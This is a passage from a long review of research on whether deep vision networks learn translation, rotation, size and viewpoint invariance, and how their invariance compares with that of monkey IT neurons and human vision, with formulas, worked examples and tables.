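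Transfer worked better from complex pictures to simple ones than the other way round. Pretraining on digits helped with Leek10 and, to a lesser degree, with Japanese characters, but not with clothing or the ShapeNet objects. Pretraining on Leek10 led to poor results on every other dataset.

### Invariance lost through further training

A network can also lose invariance it already had. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on ShapeNet objects placed all over the canvas until they were at least 95% accurate, then continued training with the same objects at the left edge only. Accuracy over the whole canvas fell to 79.56%. Biscione and Bowers call this catastrophic interference, meaning that new training overwrites the weights that an earlier ability depends on.

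This complicates the failures with complex pictures, because a network may have learned a general invariance from digits and then lost it while learning clothing. Biscione and Bowers therefore compared the networks' features before and after the second round of training. Let T be the average similarity between the features of an object at the left edge and those of the same object elsewhere, and let U be the average similarity between different objects. Their measure is

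invariance = (T − U) / (1 − U).

If T is 0.95 and U is 0.70, for example, invariance is 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83. Some untrained networks give almost the same features for every image, and without subtracting U they would count as perfectly invariant.

Untrained networks nearly always scored below 0.2 for feature similarity. After training on one moving dataset, they averaged 0.83 on new datasets, but this score fell after further training at the left edge. Much of the apparent failure to transfer invariance therefore came from networks losing it during later training. The 0.83 average was still below 1, however, and a network can give different labels to images with similar features.

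### Letters confined to part of the canvas

The networks in those experiments learned from one set of objects and met the new ones later. Biscione and Bowers also trained a VGG-16 on everything at once, with some letters confined to part of the canvas:

| Where the letters appeared in training | Result |
|---|---|
| A to R, with two letters in each of nine areas | The network recognised letters only in their own area |
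| All letters everywhere except the top right quarter | It recognised letters in that quarter only partly, though E and Z perfectly |
| T to Z at the top right, A to S everywhere else | It did not recognise A to S at the top right |
| 1, 10, 20 or 25 letters everywhere, the rest only at the top right | It never recognised the rest anywhere else |

In the last row, even after training on 25 letters in every position, the network could not recognise the 26th outside the quarter where it had been shown. The network had probably learned to use position as evidence about the label. In training, a letter at the bottom left was never a Z, so ruling out Z there caused no errors. The second row fits this explanation. The network did generalise to some extent to a quarter that had been empty in training, where position gave no evidence about which letter to expect.

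In Biscione and Bowers's experiments, the pretrained VGG-16 recognised letters across the canvas after learning them in one place. Their conclusion that a network needs to see every class in every position is therefore too strong for classes learned later. It applies better when a network learns classes together and some of them appear only in certain positions.

### Unusual photographs

Photographers tend to centre their subjects, which gives ImageNet a similar bias. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in its pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that both the position of the eyes and the distance between them fell within a narrow range. A network can classify all such pictures correctly by tolerating shifts of close-ups, so the training loss does not reward it for also tolerating shifts of a small dog in the corner of a room.

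This would explain why one-pixel shifts changed the predicted labels of unusual photographs much more often than those of typical ones. Three different networks had similar failure rates, which Azulay and Weiss attribute to the biased dataset all three trained on.

Azulay and Weiss tested whether more varied training images would make a network invariant in general. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using either unaltered images, images shrunk and moved around a black background, or images enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation made the network more stable, but mainly within the range of changes used in training. They found no sign that the networks had learned general translation invariance.

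However, Gunasekar's ResNet-18 tolerated larger shifts than those used in its training. Tolerance therefore seems to extend more easily to a larger shift of a familiar kind of image than to the same shift of an image at an unfamiliar size.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Biscione and Bowers conclude that networks can learn translation invariance, while Azulay and Weiss conclude that networks learn it only for familiar images. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Biscione and Bowers averaged accuracy over the canvas, while Azulay and Weiss counted how often the label changed after a one-pixel shift.

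A network can have high average accuracy across positions and still often switch between right and wrong answers when the object moves by one pixel. Suppose it is right at 84% of the positions along a line. If the wrong positions form one block, a one-pixel step almost never changes whether the network is right. If each wrong position stands alone between two right ones, about 32% of steps do.

The test images differed too. Biscione and Bowers tested networks on the pictures they had just learned, so only the position was new. Azulay and Weiss used photographs that the networks had not seen, so the content was new whether or not the position was. Their networks also had to choose among 1,000 categories instead of ten or 26, so a small change could more easily alter the label.

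The feature measurements show invariance for datasets the networks had never trained on, which is harder to explain if the tolerance is purely narrow. Together, the two studies suggest that learned invariance extends to new patterns but weakens as they become less like the training images. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 had more difficulty with resized characters from rare scripts than with resized English letters.

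### Rare classes

If a network learned a general rule, seeing many rotated examples of common classes should make it invariant for rare classes too. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. The largest class had 4,828 training images and the smallest had five. They rotated each image by one random angle, which stayed fixed throughout training. In two other versions of the dataset, they changed the background brightness or the stroke thickness.

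They measured how much the network's probabilities changed when they transformed a new image again. Let p be the probabilities for the original image and q those for the transformed one. The measure is the average of

Σ p log(p / q),

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they diverge.

For all three kinds of change, the networks were less invariant for classes with fewer training images. Showing images from these classes more often in the later part of training helped but did not remove the trend. To test whether the trend came from having fewer original examples of each character, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only the number of transformed copies. The trend remained. The networks' invariance for a class depended mainly on how many transformations of that class were in the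 training data.

Zhou and colleagues trained a second network to produce new variants of an image without telling it the class, and used these variants to enlarge the small classes. With changes in stroke thickness, average accuracy over the classes rose from 39.5% to 49.2%, compared with 53.6% when they used the true transformation. The second network had learned how strokes vary from the training images in the large classes and could apply this to the small ones, which the classifier had not managed by itself. They did not try this method with rotation because they knew of no network of this type that had learned to rotate images. The method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a much larger collection of photographs covering 8,142 species.

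### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) obtained more encouraging results in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* by varying how many combinations a network sees in training. They arranged each dataset as a grid, with object categories as rows and viewpoints as columns, and kept one cell from every row and column for testing. The network had therefore seen every category and every viewpoint, but not the combinations it was tested on. For example, it might see one car model from the front and another from the side, and then have to recognise the first model from the side.

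The datasets included photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, realistic computer-generated images of five car models, and MNIST digits in nine positions or at nine sizes. The networks had no pretraining and were trained to predict both the category and the viewpoint. Madan and colleagues increased the number of category and viewpoint combinations in training but kept the total number of images fixed, so each combination had fewer images.

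Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially as the number of training combinations grew, while accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat. The added combinations might have helped only because they included viewpoints closer to the missing ones. To rule this out, Madan and colleagues started with the closest viewpoints and then added increasingly distant ones, and accuracy still rose. Accuracy also rose with the number of combinations when they tested recognition of the cars from behind, although the training images showed them only from the front to the side.

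The design of the network also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the category and one for the viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network with shared layers, although the shared network was as good or slightly better on familiar ones. Madan and colleagues explain this by looking at individual units in the last convolutional layer. A unit that helps to recognise a car from any side should respond strongly to that car and equally from all viewpoints. They scored these two properties as

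selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b) and invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest response),

where a is the average response to the unit's preferred category, b is the average response to the others, and the highest and lowest are taken over viewpoints of the preferred category. For example, if a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and the responses range from 0.6 to 1.0, both scores are 0.6. The square root of their product rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks, as accuracy was. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that such units cause the better accuracy.

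With digits in nine positions, Madan and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 could recognise each digit in positions where it had not seen that digit, whereas the VGG-16 of Biscione and Bowers never recognised its confined letters elsewhere. One difference is that each digit appeared in several positions during training, while each letter appeared in only one quarter of the canvas. Another is the pooling at the end of ResNet-18. When Madan and colleagues removed it, accuracy on unseen combinations fell to the baseline, so the network's success with position depended on its architecture as well as on varied data.

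### When a network can fill in a missing pose

Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, developed a theory of when invariance learned on some objects should carry over to others. In their first experiment, they rotated every MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles and left the upright images of one digit, such as the 5, out of the training set. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the digits at angles included in training, but much worse on the missing upright digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, without the jump that might occur if the network had learned a general rule all at once.

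The theory describes networks with infinitely wide layers. Under standard assumptions, training does not change such a network's features, and the network labels a new image by comparing it with the training images. The comparison uses a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, which depends only on the architecture. If a class's training images lack a pose, the network can correctly classify an image in that pose only if the image is more similar, by this measure, to the class's other poses than to images of other classes.

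A small example shows how this works. Suppose that objects A and B have two poses each, that the correct output is +1 for A and −1 for B, and that one pose of A is missing from training. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The method gives these outputs for the missing pose:

| Similarity between A and B | Similarity between two poses of one object | Output for the missing pose |
|---|---|---|
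| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The output is positive in the top row, so the network labels the missing pose correctly. In the middle row, A looks more like B than like itself in another pose, and the network labels the missing pose incorrectly. Although the network was trained on B in both poses, the method cannot apply the change in B's appearance to A.

Perin and Deny express the error in a general formula. They arrange the images of two classes alternately around a ring and describe the similarities between them as a sum of waves. If λ is the strength of each wave, and λ_alt is the strength of the fastest wave, which alternates between the classes at every step, then

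error = (1/λ_alt) / (the mean of 1/λ over all waves).

In the top row, the four strengths are 2.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2 (λ_alt). The error is 0.83/1.58 ≈ 0.53, which is the gap between the output of 0.47 and the correct value of 1. An error below 1 leaves the label correct.

The network succeeds if the classes are different enough and the training poses are close enough together. When the training set covers many angles, a pose left out of it lies between two others that look almost the same, so the network can label it without having learned anything about rotation. Success on a missing pose is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned a general rule, unless the neighbouring poses are missing too.

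The theory also reproduces the advantage of a built-in symmetry. A convolutional network that meets the conditions for exact shift invariance corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where the error is zero. Pooling does not guarantee invariance to rotation, but the rotation errors were still very low, perhaps because rotated copies of a digit share many local patterns.

Perin and Deny conclude that ordinary networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not built into their architecture. Their evidence supports this for rotated MNIST and for networks whose features barely change in training. They acknowledge that networks whose features do change might learn symmetries, and that pretraining or other datasets might give different results.

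### Rotation, size and viewpoint for new objects

Real networks change their features, and evidence suggests that this can make them invariant for new classes. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, extended their work from shifts to rotation in the plane, size, viewpoint, brightness and contrast. They trained seven convolutional classifiers on ten ShapeNet classes, using one type of transformation at a time, and tested them on ten other classes. To avoid interference, they did not train the networks on the new classes. Instead, they compared features directly, for example by checking whether a network's features could pick out a transformed object from five candidates.

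The classifiers acquired strong invariance for the new classes, even when trained on only 50 objects. Biscione and Bowers also trained a network to decide whether two pictures showed the same object, a task on which guessing would score 50%. On new classes, the network was right more than 90% of the time for every kind of change except viewpoint. On grey photographs of real objects, accuracy was about 4% lower for most changes and about 16% lower for viewpoint.

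These results are the best evidence that the invariance networks learn is not limited to particular objects. However, the conditions were easy because the objects had no texture and stood alone on a plain background. Each network was also tested on the kind of change it had been trained on. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) suggests that this match is essential. In its experiments on artificial images, a network did well on a new task if its earlier training had involved the same transformations. Matching transformations mattered far more than the number of training images, the architecture or how closely the old and new classes were related.

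*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) tested whether invariance extends to larger changes of the same kind. Small transformers were trained on 3D shapes that had been moved, turned or resized by limited amounts, then tested on changes beyond that range. They remained largely invariant. Invariance to resizing was the easiest to achieve and invariance to shifts the hardest. A network that had to handle several of these changes together needed more transformed copies of the shapes and performed worse.

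The task was easier than it would be with photographs because the inputs were lists of point coordinates. Transformers compare points by multiplying their coordinates, and the dot product of two points stays the same when the whole shape rotates about the origin. The network could therefore use a simple invariant quantity, which has no equally simple equivalent for pixels, and its comparisons between points did stay nearly constant under rotation. The shapes also came from the categories used in training, so the test does not show transfer to new categories.

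### An experiment that could decide the question

Rotation in the plane would be the best test case, because pooling does not guarantee invariance to it and ordinary photographs contain little of it. An experimenter could train a network on 900 ImageNet classes, using photographs rotated to many angles but leaving out one wide range, then freeze the network's features and train only a new readout on the remaining 100 classes, all upright. Freezing the features would prevent the new training from overwriting what the network had learned about rotation. Showing all the new classes upright would ensure that the readout could not learn to use orientation to tell them apart.

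The test would rotate photographs of the new classes through 360 degrees in small steps. It would record accuracy at each angle and how often the predicted label changes between steps, because a good average accuracy can hide erratic predictions. Results at angles from the omitted range would show whether the network had learned a general rule or was only interpolating between familiar poses. For comparison, one network would be trained on all 1,000 classes at every angle, one would be trained only on upright photographs, and one would have rotation built into its architecture.

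If the network has learned a general rule, it should be about as accurate on the new classes as the network that saw them rotated, even for objects unlike any in the first 900 classes. If it has learned only tolerance, it should fall further behind that network as the objects become less familiar. Repeating the training with 10, 100 and 900 rotated classes, but the same number of images, would show whether a greater variety of classes closes the gap. The existing results suggest that variety would narrow it, but that the most unusual objects and the omitted angles would still cause more errors than in a network with built-in rotation invariance.

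## The view that networks and primate vision share a pattern of invariance

A network that tolerates shifts well and rotations badly could still be a good model of primate vision if people and monkeys have the same strengths and weaknesses. Several research groups have argued that they do. These researchers point out that deep networks are built much like the standard model of the ventral stream, and that similar kinds of change make recognition harder for people, monkeys and networks.

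### HMAX

Riesenhuber and Poggio start *Just One View* from the observation that many neurons in macaque IT respond to one complex shape and keep responding when it moves or changes size, but tolerate only limited rotation in depth. Their model of this, HMAX, extends Hubel and Wiesel's scheme of simple and complex cells to the whole ventral stream.

Like the neocognitron, HMAX alternates layers of S-units and C-units. S-units match their input to templates, which become more complex in successive S layers. Each C-unit takes the maximum over S-units that have the same template at neighbouring positions and sizes.

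Taking the maximum instead of the sum lets a C-unit distinguish one good match from several poor ones. Suppose a C-unit pools five edge detectors. An edge that matches one of them well gives (0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0), while a background texture that matches three of them poorly gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0). Both sums are 0.9, but the maximum is 0.9 for the edge and 0.3 for the texture. A sum would also grow with the size of the object, because a larger object activates more detectors.

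HMAX does not pool over rotation in depth at this stage. A unit tuned to one view responds to neighbouring views only because they look similar. In simulations with shapes like bent paperclips, 21 such units tolerated rotations in depth over a range of 31° on average, size changes by a factor of about 4.3, and shifts over 4.6° of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2°). The monkey neurons on which the model is based tolerated about 42° of rotation, a factor of 4 in size and 4° of shift.

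Convolutional networks also alternate filtering and pooling, but they pool only over position, so their tolerance of changes in size has to come mostly from training.

### Untangling object manifolds

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the task of the ventral stream geometrically. The values of n pixels, or the responses of n neurons, can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. As an object moves, turns and changes size, its point traces a surface called the object manifold. *Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling* (2023) describes this surface as curved and low-dimensional, since an object's position, size and pose are enough to specify a point on it.

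A linear readout multiplies each response by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. This divides the space of possible responses with a flat boundary. Two manifolds are tangled if no flat boundary separates them.

A linear readout of pixels can fail to separate two objects across all their positions. Consider a strip of four pixels with cyclic shifts, where object A is two adjacent bright pixels, [1,1,0,0], and object B is two bright pixels with a gap, [1,0,1,0]. Each object's average over all its positions is [½,½,½,½]. If a linear readout gave every shifted version of A a total above the threshold and every shifted version of B a total below it, the totals for the two averages would also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The averages are identical, so no such readout exists.

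One convolutional layer with a nonlinearity can untangle the two manifolds. The layer adds each pixel to its right-hand neighbour, subtracts 1 and replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns A into [1,0,0,0] and B into [0,0,0,0]. The new values sum to 1 for A and 0 for B wherever the objects are, so a linear readout can separate them.

DiCarlo and colleagues argue that the brain recognizes objects rapidly through a series of largely feedforward steps ending in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, in which signals pass from each area to the next without returning. Deep networks look like an example of this, because each layer feeds the next and a linear readout comes last. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* found that the best networks represented objects about as well as IT neurons do in a test that varied position, size, pose and background.

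Networks and the human visual system also process images in a matching order. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared a network with recordings of where and when activity occurred in people's brains. Successive layers corresponded to successive visual areas and to successive moments in the first few hundred milliseconds of visual processing. The architecture alone produced some similarity, but this ordering emerged only after training on object categories.

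### Cars, ships, motorcycles and animals

None of this shows that people and networks have trouble with the same transformations. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) tested whether they do in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree*. They rendered images from 65 three-dimensional models of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, varying the object's position, size, rotation in the plane and rotation in depth. At the lowest of four levels of variation, each property changed by at most 1% or 1°. At the highest, position and size changed by up to 60% in either direction, and both angles by up to 90°.

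In the main experiments, people saw an image for 25 milliseconds, then a grey screen for 25 milliseconds and a noise pattern for 100. The noise is a mask that should interrupt processing before signals from later visual areas can return to earlier ones. Participants pressed one of four keys to name the image's category. Eighty-nine people took part in ten experiments.

To find out which changes caused the errors, Kheradpisheh and colleagues held one property fixed and varied the other three. If accuracy is much higher with one property fixed, changes in that property must be hard to handle.

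On a plain background, people were more than 90% accurate even at the highest level. Without rotation in depth, they stayed at about 95% across all levels. On photographs of unrelated scenes, removing rotation in depth raised accuracy at the highest level by about 20 percentage points. Fixing the object's size or its angle in the plane helped less, and keeping it centred helped least. Rotation in depth was the hardest variation and position the easiest for all four categories.

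Kheradpisheh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of a 19-layer VGG. They used 300 training images per category, with the same kind and level of variation as the test images. Both networks were more accurate than people, and the order of difficulty was the same for networks and people. Rotation in depth was hardest, followed by size, rotation in the plane and position.

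They also report that the accuracies of people and networks were significantly correlated. This is weaker evidence than the shared order, because the correlation covers all four levels of variation. Both people's and networks' accuracy falls from the lowest level to the highest, so the correlation could be high even if the order of the four transformations differed between them. When only one property varied at a time, the networks were close to 100% accurate at every level, so their accuracy could differ only slightly between transformations.

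Kheradpisheh and colleagues attribute the networks' tolerance of changes in position to shared weights. But shared weights give only equivariance, and the classifier received separate inputs for each position in the feature maps. The classifier probably learned to ignore position partly because its training images showed objects in many places.

### Eight networks

*Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016), a companion study, tested eight networks, HMAX and 26 people. It added aeroplanes as a fifth category and used seven levels of variation. The study varied all the properties together, so its results can't be used to rank the transformations, but they show what kind of system comes close to human accuracy.

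Almost every model did well on images with little variation. On the easiest images with natural backgrounds, a linear classifier applied directly to the pixels was more accurate than most of the deep networks. On the hardest, it did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, and HMAX did only slightly better. Two of the eight-layer networks were statistically indistinguishable from people on these hardest images, and VGG-19 was more accurate than people.

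HMAX's failure shows that alternating filters with pooling is not enough. Kheradpisheh and colleagues attribute the failure to HMAX's features, which it takes at random from the training images instead of learning which ones are useful. The trained networks therefore support the idea of a hierarchy better than HMAX does, although Riesenhuber and Poggio designed HMAX to reproduce the brain's invariance.

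Kheradpisheh and colleagues also compared how people and networks group images. For each pair of images, they calculated how much a network's features differed and how differently people had categorised the two images. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.2, even for the networks most similar to people. Among the eight-layer networks, the most accurate were not the most similar to people, so human-level accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network represents objects as people do.

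### Monkey neurons and equal changes to the image

A shift of 60% and a rotation of 90° have no common unit, so the order of difficulty could simply reflect the chosen ranges. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, addressed this by making every transformation change the image by the same amount. They measured the change as

Δ = Σ |x(p) − (Tx)(p)|,

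the sum over all pixels p of the absolute difference in brightness between the original image x and the transformed image Tx.

They took ten objects on a black background, including animals, cars and a shoe, rotated each in depth by 30° and by 75°, and calculated Δ for both rotations. They then shifted, shrank and turned the original image until each change gave the same Δ. The table shows the average changes required.

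| Transformation | Smaller change | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation in depth | 30° | 75° |
| Rotation in the plane | 11° | 40° |
| Size relative to the original | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Shift (visual angle) | 0.9° | 2.7° |

Ratan Murty and Arun recorded from 127 IT neurons in two monkeys. For each neuron, they calculated the correlation between its responses to the ten original objects and its responses to the transformed ones. A high correlation means that the neuron keeps its preferences among the objects, which is less strict than invariance because the responses themselves can change. For example, if a neuron fires 10, 20 and 30 times a second for three objects and 5, 10 and 15 times when the objects are smaller, the correlation is 1 even though every response has halved.

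For the smaller change, the four transformations did not differ significantly. For the larger change, 51 neurons had a significant correlation across size and 57 across position, compared with 38 across rotation in the plane and 35 across rotation in depth. The same neurons tended to tolerate several transformations. For example, 31 tolerated changes of both size and position, compared with about 23 expected if the two tolerances were independent.

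They also trained a linear readout to identify the original objects from the responses of all the neurons, and tested it on the transformed objects. The table shows its accuracy for the larger change in three sets of four objects, where guessing would score 25%. The times in brackets are measured from the appearance of the image to peak accuracy.

| Objects | Size | Position | Rotation in the plane | Rotation in depth |
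|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four animals | 52% (120 ms) | 55% (140 ms) | 49% (160 ms) | 32% (180 ms) |
| Four cars | 43% (120 ms) | 43% (120 ms) | 32% (100 ms) | 29% (140 ms) |
| Car, animal, motorbike, shoe | 82% (100 ms) | 66% (100 ms) | 50% (120 ms) | 43% (160 ms) |

Rotation in depth gave the lowest accuracy and the latest peak in every set. Ratan Murty and Arun conclude that, whatever the objects, the neurons generalise more strongly and sooner across size and position than across either rotation. The results for strength support this in all three sets, although for animals generalisation was only slightly weaker across rotation in the plane than across size and position. The results for timing are less consistent, because for cars the readout peaked earlier for rotation in the plane than for size or position.

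They then measured tolerance in the same way in VGG-16, using the layer whose responses best matched IT. This layer also tolerated changes in size and position better than either rotation. Raw pixels, a model of V1 and the network's second layer had a different pattern, so the order does not follow directly from how much the image changes. Across all the images, the chosen layer's pattern of differences correlated with that of IT at 0.71. The neurons' reliability was 0.92, so the network did not capture some of the structure in their responses.

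### Why the two studies rank size differently

Both studies found that rotation in depth is hard to handle and changes in position are easy. But Kheradpisheh and colleagues ranked changes in size as the second hardest, while Ratan Murty and Arun found them about as easy as changes in position. The two studies' experiments differed in several ways.

| | Kheradpisheh and colleagues | Ratan Murty and Arun |
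|---|---|---|
| Smallest object relative to the original | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Largest rotation in the plane | 90° | About 40° |
| Background in the network test | Unrelated photographs | Black |
| Training of the readout | On transformed images | On one version of each object |
| Task | Name the category | Identify the object |

The range of sizes is part of the explanation. An object at 0.4 times its original width covers 16% of its original area, while one at 0.71 times covers 50%. A small object is also harder to find in a detailed photograph than on a black background, especially when the image is shown for only 25 milliseconds. Kheradpisheh and colleagues had expected rotation in the plane to cause more difficulty than changes in size, and they suggest that changing an object's size alters the amount of information in the image.

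The range of sizes can't be the whole explanation, because Kheradpisheh and colleagues also used larger rotations. How the readout was trained probably also matters. Turning a picture preserves nearly all its detail, so a readout trained on turned pictures can learn to use it, but no training can restore the detail lost in shrinking. With a readout trained this way, Kheradpisheh and colleagues mainly measured how much useful information remained after a transformation. Ratan Murty and Arun's readout was trained on only one version of each object, so it measured how well the neurons' responses carried over to the other version. By that measure, a turned object can be difficult even though nearly all its detail remains.

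The two studies used closely related networks, VGG-19 and VGG-16, and in each study the network had the same order as the primates tested with it. This agreement under two different designs favours the view that networks and primates share a pattern of invariance. But the order changes with the images and the readout, so it is not a fixed property of a network.

### Position and size in IT

In the four-pixel example, the untangled map [1,0,0,0] identifies object A and shows where it is. IT responses also carry this kind of information. When macaques viewed 64 objects in many positions, sizes and poses on complex backgrounds, linear readouts of the recorded responses recovered all three properties more accurately from IT than from V4, the area before it, including position, which the ventral stream might seem to discard.

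Two imaginary neurons show how a system can keep position and still recognise an object anywhere. Let a be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let p be the object's position. The neurons respond with

r₁ = a + p and r₂ = a − p.

Neither response is invariant, but (r₁ + r₂)/2 = a gives the category in every position, and (r₁ − r₂)/2 = p gives the position of either animal. Recognition therefore requires only that some weighted sum of the responses does not change with position.

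Networks share this property. A network trained only to categorise objects also came to represent their position, size and pose, and its last hidden layer gave the best estimates of all three. This result is one of the better arguments that networks resemble primate vision, because training did not directly reward the network for keeping this information. It also fits Islam and colleagues' finding that position information survives global average pooling in a ResNet-18.

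### What a shared order of difficulty can prove

Four transformations can be ranked by difficulty in 24 orders. If all were equally likely, people and networks would rarely share one by chance, but the images themselves make some orders much more likely than others. Rotation in depth hides some surfaces and reveals others, so it should be hard for almost any system that recognises objects from pictures. Shifting an object within the frame preserves its whole shape, so it should be easy for any system with experience of different positions. If the images fix the hardest and easiest transformations, only two orders remain, and two unrelated systems would agree half the time.

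There is little human evidence on whether changes in size are harder to handle than rotation in the plane. The clearest difference, about 10 percentage points, came from an experiment with five subjects, who saw each image for only 12.5 milliseconds. The experiment that varied one property at a time also had only five subjects. In the main experiment, with 20 people, the results for size and rotation in the plane both lay between those for position and depth.

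A trained readout can also make a network look more invariant than it is. *Invariant visual object recognition* criticises placing a powerful decoder after a model of the ventral stream, because some single IT neurons in the brain are themselves tolerant of changes in position and view. In the example of the two imaginary neurons, the readout supplies an invariance that neither neuron has. The paper also argues that much of IT's function is to recognise an individual object or face from different views, which a test of broad categories does not measure.

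This objection applies most strongly to Kheradpisheh and colleagues. They selected 600 images per category, made from about 16 models, or nearly 40 per model. Since they divided the images at random, the classifier had almost certainly trained on other images of the models it was tested on. Ratan Murty and Arun avoid most of the problem because they also measured single neurons and single network units, and their readout had no training on the transformed versions. Their evidence for a shared pattern is therefore stronger, although it comes from ten objects and one network.

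The brief exposures also limit the comparison. Kheradpisheh and colleagues used them to isolate the first pass of signals through the visual system, the part that feedforward networks could plausibly model. They expect people would do better with more time, so the networks' higher accuracy doesn't show that networks recognise transformed objects better than people normally do. They also acknowledge that a mask may not block all feedback.

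Ratan Murty and Arun argue that tolerance to rotation arises later in monkey IT because it is harder to compute, and they cite its weakness in VGG-16 as support. But VGG-16 processes each image in a single pass, and they compared the strength of its tolerance within one layer, not how it develops over time. The delay in IT could instead come from signals that circulate within IT or return from other areas, which VGG-16 cannot reproduce.

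Even a close match between networks and primate vision would not identify the mechanism behind invariance. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that networks with quite different architectures predict responses in human IT well after training and fitting to the brain data. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* argues that training a network to categorise objects can lead to more than one representation, and calls the question of how IT achieves invariance largely open.

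Kheradpisheh and colleagues go further and suggest that people, like the networks, may recognise objects mainly by matching two-dimensional patterns, because the networks show the same order of difficulty without built-in three-dimensional models of objects. The results do show that a system without such models can do the task. But if the images largely determine the order of difficulty, a system with three-dimensional models might have the same one, since it would also have to work out an object's shape from partly hidden surfaces. The researchers themselves warn that having the same difficulties doesn't mean that people and networks handle the transformations in the same way.

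### Whether brains and networks change in the same way

A transformation could reduce two systems' accuracy by the same amount while changing their responses in unrelated ways, because accuracy doesn't measure changes in the representation. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, proposes a test of whether the two systems change in corresponding ways.

The idea is close to equivariance. Suppose a change to the image changes brain activity b to T_B b and network features m to T_M m, and let h translate brain activity into network features. The two systems preserve the same change if

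h(T_B b) = T_M h(b).

Changing the brain activity and then mapping it to network activity gives the same result as mapping it first and then making the corresponding change in the network.

In practice, Kamitani describes the difference between two images as a vector Δ in a third system's features, for example those of DINOv2. One linear map predicts the resulting change in brain activity, B(Δ), and another predicts the change in the network's features, M(Δ). The mismatch is

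score = the mean of ‖h(B(Δ)) − M(Δ)‖ / the same mean after shuffling the pairs.

Kamitani averages this with the corresponding score for translation in the other direction. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means agreement no better than for shuffled pairs.

A simulation shows why the new score might reveal more than an overall measure of similarity. The simulated brain encoded horizontal and vertical position, size, angle and colour. One model kept only the two position coordinates, and another kept only size, angle and colour. Both models scored 0.99 on a standard measure of correlation, but the new score distinguished them. The first model scored 0.02 for changes of position and about 0.57 for the other changes, and the second model had the reverse pattern.

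Kamitani then applied the method to brain scans of five people who had looked at photographs of objects, and to AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Brains and networks agreed most closely on the difference between animate and inanimate things, with an average score of 0.39, where lower scores mean closer agreement. The other five properties in the main analysis scored between 0.52 and 0.72. For brightness and fine detail, agreement was closest in early visual areas and shallow layers, while for animacy and the real-world size of objects it was closest in higher areas and deeper layers.

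These results support a selective similarity between brains and networks, but they don't yet cover geometric invariance. The photographs showed different objects, not the same object moved, turned or resized, and real-world size refers to an object's actual size, whatever its size in the picture. B(Δ) and M(Δ) are also linear predictions, so the score does not directly compare measured changes in the brain with measured changes in the network. Kamitani says that sharper tests will need brain recordings with controlled transformations. Ratan Murty and Arun's images would suit such a test because each object appears in its original form and after four transformations of equal magnitude.

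## The view that networks and people recognise transformed objects in different ways

Networks and people could find the same transformations hardest but still differ in their accuracy and in which objects they misidentify. The strongest evidence of a difference comes from familiar objects in unusual poses. People recognise almost all of these objects if they have time to look, but many image classifiers often fail.

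### Strange poses of familiar objects

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) placed 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in front of a virtual camera. Inception-v3, a convolutional network, classified 83% of the images correctly when the objects stood upright, even though they faced in every direction. Its median accuracy per object was 3.09% when the objects had random positions, distances and angles.

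Rotation alone doesn't explain this drop, because the network's correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues therefore also started from random poses that the network classified correctly and changed one property at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically 8° to 10°, and the smallest sideways shift was 2 pixels. But because the starting poses were random, many may already have been close to ones the network misclassified.

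Training AlexNet on strange poses reduced its error rate on the 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so training on one school bus did little to help the network recognise another.

Like Abbas and Deny, Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how well people recognise the same images.

### People and networks on the same images

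Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They took 3D models from 51 ImageNet categories and rendered each object upright and in 180 random orientations, without a background. They ran the images through Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the most robust network in Abbas and Deny's tests. For each object they kept the upright image, a rotated image that EfficientNet classified correctly and one that it misclassified. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six objects, so the final set had 147 images (51 upright, 51 rotated and correctly classified, and 45 rotated and misclassified).

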